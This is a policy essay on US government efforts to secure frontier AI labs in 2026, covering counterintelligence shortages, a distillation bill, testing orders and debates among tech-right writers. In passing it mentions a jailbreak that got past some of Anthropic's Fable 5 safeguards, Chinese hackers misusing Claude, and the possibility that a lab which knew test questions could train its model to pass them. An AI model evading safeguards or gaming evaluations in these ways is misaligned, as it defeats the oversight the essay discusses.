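The 120 days ended on Saturday, October 3. That weekend the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the public's interests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Nothing public connects the force with the partnerships, and its purpose is much broader, so the timing may be a coincidence. Its weaknesses might still matter to the labs. It lacked expertise and faced difficulties with partnerships, according to Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and CISA had no part in it.

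Washington came closest to keeping a promise with the September 8 advisory on Chinese distillation, which came out before the deadline and dealt with the one threat that section 4(c) singles out. But the agencies published it, so labs could read it without a partnership. A partner lab should get the information left out of the public version, such as which of the lab's accounts the agencies suspect.

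The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that there are no partnerships. A lab might not want China to know what kinds of help it had needed, and the president ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. But labs and the White House tend to publicize their agreements with each other, and releasing basic facts, such as how many companies had signed up, would reveal little.

Money may be part of the problem. Agencies have to carry out the memorandum with whatever funds Congress gives them, and section 4(c) provides no funding. Sharing an existing intelligence report costs little, but vetting thousands of employees or protecting a data center is expensive.

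### A bill to punish the copiers

Congress has paid more attention to distillation than to spying. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar wrote the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to protect only "closed-source, American-owned" models, according to the text published by Congress. The restriction makes sense because anyone can download an open-weight model without attacking it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on April 22, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

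The bill would put the Commerce Department in charge of naming distillers and preparing penalties, but the government can already do some of this, as it did with the September advisory and the sanctions on Ding's company. IAPS had recommended considering two existing tools, a 2022 law on intellectual property theft and the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed foreign firms. The bill would mainly make the government look for distillers regularly, even when a president wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

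In July the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally favors the technology industry, argued that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets were probably too weak to stop organized distillation. But it wanted the bill changed so that it would not discourage legitimate research. A bill that punished people based on how many questions they asked would catch academics who test models for bias, so a good definition would have to consider what people did with the answers.

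The bill does not appear to have become law. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

FAI's writers may have had more success with other bills that day. The committee also approved the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of the most essential chipmaking machines, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Hammond had asked for such rewards in 2025, and he and King wrote an article supporting the MATCH Act. A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $100 million, which Drayson said was in line with King's recommendation. None of these bills would help labs detect spies on their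 staff.

### Who would do the work?

Federal help against espionage depends on trained counterintelligence staff. On October 6, NPR reported that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their positions, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). Several offices had also cut their number of squads in half. These figures probably describe the same shortage rather than separate cuts that compound, because the NPR reporter put the losses at up to 50 percent in some offices (Lucas, 2026, *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow*).

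The heads of FBI field offices moved agents and analysts out of counterintelligence after the bureau's leaders made it clear that violent crime, gangs and illegal immigration came first. They then assigned new staff to those priorities instead of refilling the counterintelligence jobs. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, did not specifically order the cuts. Losing the analysts has made it harder to open investigations and make sense of evidence.

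The FBI has lost more than 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its net loss is over 650, so it must have hired roughly 850, but new agents are a poor substitute for those who have followed Chinese intelligence officers for years.

NPR relied on five anonymous people, who may think their own specialty deserves more staff. But Marcus's *‘Patel needs to wake up’* reports similar warnings from former senior agents, and the administration has openly moved thousands of agents to immigration cases. None of the published figures is for the San Francisco office, which covers most of the frontier labs, and the bureau may have spared it.

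The counterintelligence center under the Director of National Intelligence also went from five directors to one during 2025, and officials expected severe budget cuts to follow, Government Executive (2025) reported. The center's work includes making sure that agencies running double agents do not undermine one another's operations.

The shortages affect some promises more than others. The NSA can warn a lab about hackers and test its network without the FBI. But if the NSA overhears a Chinese officer discussing an engineer at OpenAI, finding out whether the engineer is a spy, a target or a person with the same name is mostly the FBI's job inside the United States. An understaffed squad might take months to reach the case, and meanwhile the lab would have to decide whether to revoke the engineer's access.

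Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say this help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, November 11, 2026). The executives may not work at AI labs, but their complaint fits what an industry expert told Mitch and colleagues, that the government shares too few useful assessments. A lab that expects to give more than it gets has less reason to be "willing."

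### Requests and results

The table sets the main requests beside the federal measure that comes nearest to each. A match means only that the two are similar.

| Request | Who made it | Nearest federal measure | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence for labs | Feith; Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood | NSPM-11 partnerships | Public advisory on distillation; no announced partnerships |
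| Mock attacks on labs | Aschenbrenner; Mahmood | NSPM-11 partnerships | None announced |
| Vetting of lab staff | Aschenbrenner (compulsory); Feith (as a service) | NSPM-11 partnerships | None announced |
| A counterintelligence mission that includes the FBI | Feith | None | Many FBI squads short of staff |
| Early access for federal cyber defenders | King | EO 14409 framework | Running in some form; rules unpublished in mid-October |
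| Consequences for distillers | Feith | Model theft bill | Unanimous committee vote |
| Secure data centers for government work | Hammond; Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood | Action Plan; NSPM-11 plan for computing facilities | NIST draft analysis |
| Compulsory security standards | Aschenbrenner; Crovitz; Mahmood | Pentagon framework for its own contractors | Unpublished when Mahmood testified in April |
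| Compulsory reports to the government | Hammond; Crovitz; Mahmood | None | None |

The White House took up the requests that the labs would welcome and mostly left out those that would impose requirements on them. This might reflect lobbying or the administration's dislike of regulation. Offering help is also legally easier, because a president can tell agencies to do it but generally needs a statute or a contract to impose duties on a private company.

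Feldman and colleagues' November 30 article directed eight proposals to the president, not Congress. They argue that lab security is more than a business decision, a position that goes further than a memorandum for willing companies. Without Congress, a president's most obvious option is the purchasing condition Crovitz suggested, but it would have little effect on a lab the Pentagon had already cut off.

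## Why welcome this role for the state and resist other mandates?

The White House's measures mostly help the labs and otherwise leave them alone, but the tech-right writers who asked for federal help also want some requirements imposed on the labs. Hammond wants the government to be able to compel labs to reveal what they are building. Crovitz wants a legal duty to report break-ins, and Mahmood wants binding security standards. Ball, who has written the most about oversight, wants licensed auditors inside the largest labs. Each of them objects to some mandates, though not to the same ones.

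### What each writer rejects

Hammond mainly objects to rules about what models say and to a separate set of AI laws in every state. In the Foundation for American Innovation's July 2025 response to the Action Plan, he called the European Union's AI Act "sclerotic" and backed limits on some federal AI money for states whose rules hold the technology back. Although he wants a 24-hour federal center watching the labs, he also faulted the plan for lacking a strategy to protect privacy and civil liberties, because AI makes government surveillance and censorship much cheaper.

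King rejected strict licensing in June 2026, but Crovitz is hard to count as an opponent of mandates, since the December 2025 op-ed that The Greek Courier reposted is mostly requests for them.

Ball has opposed some mandates and proposed others. He fought California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supports its successor, SB 53, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. He thinks early rules are hard to replace, so a premature one could cause the outcome it was supposed to prevent. But the Foundation for American Innovation's list of his articles includes one supporting mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

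In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. Ball gave his reasons most fully in *What Should Be Done*, a June 26, 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that labs make many models, and that better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability, so any threshold based on a model's size soon goes out of date. He added that some of the danger comes from unreleased models that labs use internally, and that a model's weights might in future change every day or differ between users, which would leave a regulator with no fixed product to approve.

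Ball's alternative starts from laws in California, New York and Illinois that make the largest labs publish their safety and security plans. He wants a federal version of these laws, and government-licensed private auditors to check whether labs follow their plans. The government could reward certified labs with federal contracts or protection from some lawsuits, or forbid uncertified labs to operate. That last option amounts to licensing the company, so he objects to officials approving each product, not to licensing itself. He concedes that at first the auditors would mostly hold labs to plans the labs wrote themselves.

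He doesn't object to government testing either. On May 5, 2026, he proposed a voluntary scheme in which federal staff at CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models before release. Three days later, on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), he discussed why the executive branch had no clear legal authority to make such testing compulsory. In June, President Trump signed an order that also created voluntary testing but put the NSA in the lead and classified the tests.

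Ball disliked this version. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from the same month, he praised the NSA's hacking skill but feared a future in which it tested models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could discuss. A few busy officials, many of them new to AI, would then decide who could use the country's most powerful technology. He thought a government monopoly on frontier AI would endanger civil liberties whoever was president. He also thought officials would make worse decisions, because a society working on a problem in public finds better answers than a closed group.

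Others on the right are more comfortable with secrecy. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls for light-touch coordination in which the government gets early and, where appropriate, classified information about what labs find in their own tests. A lab that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, but this only justifies keeping the questions secret. The government could still publish which models the scheme covers, who decides, and how long a decision may take.

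### Where the line might fall

These writers' arguments suggest several tests for which mandates are acceptable, though none of the writers has set out a general theory. The table applies each test to three hard cases.

| Possible line | Binding security standard | Ban on foreign staff | Limits on open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state may help against a foreign enemy but not control a firm's conduct | Unclear, since it fights spies by controlling the firm | Unclear, for the same reason | Forbidden, though a release also reaches the enemy |
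| Help may be voluntary but not compulsory | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Defense is a federal duty, and states should stay out | Allowed if federal | Allowed if federal | Allowed if federal |
| Known threats justify action, but speculative harms do not | Allowed against disloyal staff; doubtful against theft of weights | Doubtful, since few known cases involve AI staff | Depends on what the model can already do |

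The clearest way to justify federal security help while opposing other mandates is to insist that the help be voluntary, but only King and the White House come close to that position. Hammond, Crovitz and Mahmood all want some compulsion.

The distinction between federal and state roles explains why the tech right dislikes a patchwork of state laws, but not why it opposes a single federal safety law, which that distinction would allow as readily as a federal security law. People at FAI also disagree about state regulation. Hammond wants Washington to discourage states from regulating AI, while Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that their disclosure laws were successes, though he complained about other state laws, such as Illinois' ban on AI mental-health services.

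The distinction between known threats and speculative harms has held up worst. In late 2025 a leaked draft executive order called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion," according to Ball, who considered this a serious mistake. At the time, the theft of a frontier model's weights was speculative in the same sense, whereas the misuse of Claude by Chinese hackers had already been documented. Anyone who consistently put known threats first in 2026 would therefore act against misuse of models before theft of weights, the opposite of what a writer who wants protection without regulation would choose.

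Another distinction fits more of these writers' proposals: the government may demand information but not require permission. It covers Hammond's compulsory disclosures, Crovitz's incident reports and the state laws Ball supports, and it explains their shared dislike of a federal agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Mahmood's standards go beyond demanding information, and so would Ball's certificates if the government made them compulsory. The distinction also depends on officials being content to know about a dangerous model without acting against it.

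### A security standard that binds the labs

A compulsory security standard is meant to keep out foreign spies, but it does so by regulating how a company runs its computers, buildings and staff. Ball comes closest to saying who should do that regulating. He wants national security agencies to help labs against foreign hackers because the government has most of the relevant knowledge, but he thinks they are ill-suited to being regulators.

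Ball's reasoning supports a government standard more than he acknowledges. He argues that labs should write the first safety plans because nobody else knows enough to write good ones. If the job should go to whoever knows most, the NSA should have a large say in how labs defend themselves against Chinese intelligence. Ball could reply that the NSA can advise without the power to punish, for example by briefing the private auditors who would check the labs in his system. But the auditors would need security clearances, and unless someone set a minimum standard, a lab could pass by following a weak security plan.

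Security and safety mandates have also been hard to separate in practice. SB 1047, which Ball fought, would have required large developers to protect their models against unauthorized access, a version of what Mahmood now wants. The fight was mostly about other provisions, above all liability. A writer can consistently oppose the whole bill and support that one clause, but the disagreement is then about which duties are clear enough to enforce without slowing the labs too much, not about security versus safety. A duty to store the weights where only 60 people can reach them is clearer than a duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

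### A ban on foreign staff

In a 2025 comment for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond asked the State Department to organize an "AI Talent Network" of close allies to attract researchers to the United States. A ban on all foreign staff would defeat that purpose, but his position leaves room for a ban on Chinese citizens alone, since China would not be in the network.

Splice Today's opinion piece *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* argues for stricter control by asking readers to imagine an American engineer leading model training at a top lab in Hangzhou. It says Beijing would never allow this, while frontier work in America requires nothing like a security clearance. The piece is probably right about China, but copying China's restrictions would mean losing researchers, as opponents of a ban warn.

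For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic appears to have operated under something close to a ban on foreign staff. The Commerce Department's export order reportedly made the company stop using two of its models internally, so American employees lost access along with foreign ones. Employers know their staff's citizenship and could restrict access for foreign employees alone if given enough warning, but Ball says the government gave about 90 minutes' notice. A ban announced months ahead would be less disruptive, but the lab would still lose the same people.

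### Giving the weights away

FAI's writers want the state to guard the labs' models, but they also want American companies to release open-weight models, which Chinese intelligence can download too. Hammond has proposed federal checks to help promote American open models abroad, a plan he calls "Open Source Diplomacy." In July 2025 he called such models a boon to researchers and small businesses and essential for some sensitive government work.

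These writers justify involving taxpayers and spies on the grounds that the state would be protecting the country. By that reasoning, if the theft of a model would be a national disaster, so would its release, because a Chinese military unit gains the same abilities from downloading a model as from stealing it. The easy defense, that an owner has the right to give a model away and a thief has no right to take it, works only if the state is protecting the company's property.

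Hammond's own writing points to a better defense. He wants America to capture foreign markets while containing the Chinese Communist Party's access to the "most advanced technology," which suggests guarding the newest models and giving away older ones. The lag between the two countries gives a rough test of when a model is old enough to release. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, the weights of a year-old American model give Chinese labs little they could not already build, while the weights of a three-month-old model would give them about four months of progress. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar before Clayton, in June put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), though others think China has nearly closed the gap. By this test, the shorter the lag, the sooner a model is safe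 to release.

The test covers only competition with China. A year-old model can still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. In *Locked Down*, an essay on how governments take control of AI, Leicht points out that the administration accepted Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 because of its classifiers, separate programs that screen out dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without classifiers, so this safeguard doesn't work for open models. Leicht reports that some officials were already considering restrictions on them.

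Supporters of open models answer that defenders get the same tools as attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a newsletter on AI policy, replies that equal access is not enough, because defenders need time to fix their systems before attackers can search them for flaws. King's proposal for early federal access depends on the same head start, which would be lost if a lab published the weights of its best hacking model on the first day.

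Ball has become more cautious about open models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he remained a "spiritual supporter" of open source but that the economics and security problems were "pretty rough." He expects the best closed models to stay ahead for some time and hopes American labs will keep releasing some open ones. He is more enthusiastic about open models for robots, which he can't imagine posing the same security threat. This is a workable compromise, but it means his support for open models no longer extends to the systems he most wants the state to guard.

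### The draft that Trump dropped

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI. The draft would have set up a framework for the government to "vet the national security risks" of new models, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. Sacks had reportedly fought the draft.

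Trump signed a revised version 12 days later that cut the period for examining models from 90 days to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* approves of the cut because 90 days is longer than a lab's whole product cycle. Leicht concluded that Sacks had won only a slight delay and the shorter period. Cabinet officials frightened by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model still got their scheme.

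The episode shows how divided the right was. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Lawfare. Sacks objected to a nominally voluntary scheme. Hammond mocked the administration for promoting "X-ray glasses" and then panicking when it learned they could see through its own walls, and he mocked those who blamed the manufacturer for pointing this out.

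### The order that took two models off the market

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with strict safeguards. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball 2026) reports that officials soon learned of a jailbreak that got past some of the safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government put both models under export controls on June 12, barring foreign persons everywhere from using them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were American, so it shut off both models for everyone.

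Ball warned that much of this was unclear, including how bad the jailbreak was and what officials had demanded. Anthropic said many openly available models had the same weakness. Officials changed their explanation over time and settled on Anthropic's plan to give SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, more access. Ball saw the company as an ally whose defenses were worth improving. He thought the government had acted from a mix of real fear, inexperience and politics. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court over the supply chain designation. Ball had called the designation an unforced error and said he would have resigned over it.

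On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and to all its own staff. The suspension of Fable 5 ended on June 30, after 18 days. Ball notes that labs recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, Anthropic lost about 15 percent of it.

The order is the worst result for anyone who relies on the distinction between foreign enemies and a firm's own conduct. Export controls are meant to deny technology to foreigners, but here they determined whether an American company could sell its product to Americans. In May, Ball had discussed the lack of legal authority for compulsory testing. That gap did not protect Anthropic, because officials could stop sales under a law unrelated to testing.

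### Has the voluntary framework become a license?

Ball wrote on June 26 that the June 2 order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." By then OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials who would give approval, knew what a lab had to do to get it. CAISI's staff might have known, but the center had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis, and senior officials had fired its new director within days.

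Conner was still calling the scheme de facto licensing in October. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had used nearly the same words from the start, arguing that no lab acting in its own interest would stay out. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* disagreed, arguing that the clause barring mandatory licensing had ruled out an FDA for AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, fell between the two, describing the scheme as voluntary in form but built on a lasting system for reviewing models.

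The critics were right that two leading labs held back models in June because officials wanted them to. Their case for blaming the framework is weaker. Agencies had until August 1 to design it, so it did not exist when Anthropic held back its models. Officials used export law for one lab and a request for the other.

Whether the scheme still works as a license depends on what happens to a lab that releases a model without asking. Leicht thinks no sensible developer would now take that risk, in which case officials may never have to refuse anyone. To outsiders, this would look just like sincere cooperation, especially because the government has decided to keep the rules secret.

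### Does accepting protection invite control?

In Leicht's account, government control can grow without bad intentions. Officials see a new model early to help, then realize they could object. They ask for a few more days to finish their tests, and the lab agrees because it wants to stay on good terms. Each new worry, such as distillation, jailbreaks or stolen weights, becomes another reason for labs to ask permission. Officials overreach, then soften the restrictions after an outcry, but some part usually remains.

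Security help would give the government leverage over the labs. NSA staff who had broken into a lab in a mock attack would know where it is weak. A lab that relied on federal vetting and warnings couldn't quickly replace the vetting and couldn't replace the warnings at all. Officials could withdraw any of this help in a dispute over something else.

Even so, the events of June count against the simplest version of this worry. The export order came a week after the memorandum that invited agencies to form security partnerships, and months before the agencies had to form any. Anthropic lost control of its models without having accepted such a partnership, and refusing one would not have prevented the loss. The cause was the belief that a frontier model is a strategic asset that foreigners must not get, which is also the main reason the tech right gives for protecting the labs. A government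 that accepts this argument may do more than warn labs about hackers.

The Defense Production Act raises the same difficulty. Hammond asked the president to use Title I of the act to speed up production of data center parts. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and Ball acknowledged that officials could in principle use that power to commandeer the labs' computers. He said that the Action Plan he drafted refers obliquely to the military taking over data centers in a national crisis. He doubts this will happen, because the state needs the labs and because banks, universities and manufacturers that depend on AI would resist. That resistance would be much weaker if only a few approved organizations had the best models, which gives him a reason to want AI in wide use.

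Most of the proposed remedies try to limit the government rather than refuse its help. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free speech. Leicht wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon, civilian agencies to keep a role alongside the intelligence agencies, and outside evaluators to become better at testing models than the NSA.

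Congress probably can no longer create an independent AI regulator. In late June the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire the heads of most agencies at will, so Congress could not shield the leaders of an AI commission from him. Ball agreed with the ruling and sees it as a reason to leave technical judgments to private auditors. But the government would license those auditors, and a president who could threaten their licenses might influence them almost as easily as he could fire a commissioner. Having several auditors would help, since it is harder to pressure all of them at once.

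### Who gains?

A less flattering explanation is that these writers want whatever suits the labs. The labs would like free government intelligence, better-protected models and trouble for their Chinese competitors, and would rather not be regulated. FAI's corporate donors and Crovitz's job at Palantir give some basis for this suspicion. In his paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood quoted OpenAI's call for the government to work with industry against distillation and said his institute agreed. Ball criticized the limits on OpenAI's new model ten days before he joined the company.

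This explains the White House's choices better than it explains the writers'. Hammond and Mahmood would hardly have asked for compulsory disclosure and binding standards if they were working for the labs. Ball's timing looks worse, but he was arguing for regulating companies instead of models a year before he joined OpenAI, and he disclosed the upcoming job in the essay. His remark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all sounded supportive of private auditors is more telling, because companies rarely welcome a regulator they expect to hurt them.

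Such a system could also entrench the leading companies. Ball expects large businesses to avoid uncertified labs and insurers to be wary of them, even if certification is optional. If certification cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of a $20 billion lab budget but 10% of a startup's $500 million budget. Exempting small companies would solve only part of the problem, because their customers might demand a certificate anyway. Federal security help also favors large companies, since agencies with few counterintelligence officers will send them to the biggest targets.

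Not all of FAI's advice favors the leaders, however. Open-weight models compete directly with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and Hammond asked the government to change federal purchasing rules that favor large technology companies. His disclosure rule would also have mostly spared smaller rivals.

Some of the inconsistency may come from whom conservatives trust. Many are used to thinking of the Pentagon and the NSA as defenders and of regulators as obstacles, so a security rule from the Pentagon seems less intrusive to them than the same rule from a consumer agency. That would explain Mahmood's readiness to give the Pentagon authority over a company it was fighting in court. But Ball distrusts the intelligence agencies as regulators and would rather have private auditors do the work, so this kind of trust can't explain his position. His position is the most consistent of the group, but it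 also depends the most on institutions that barely exist yet.
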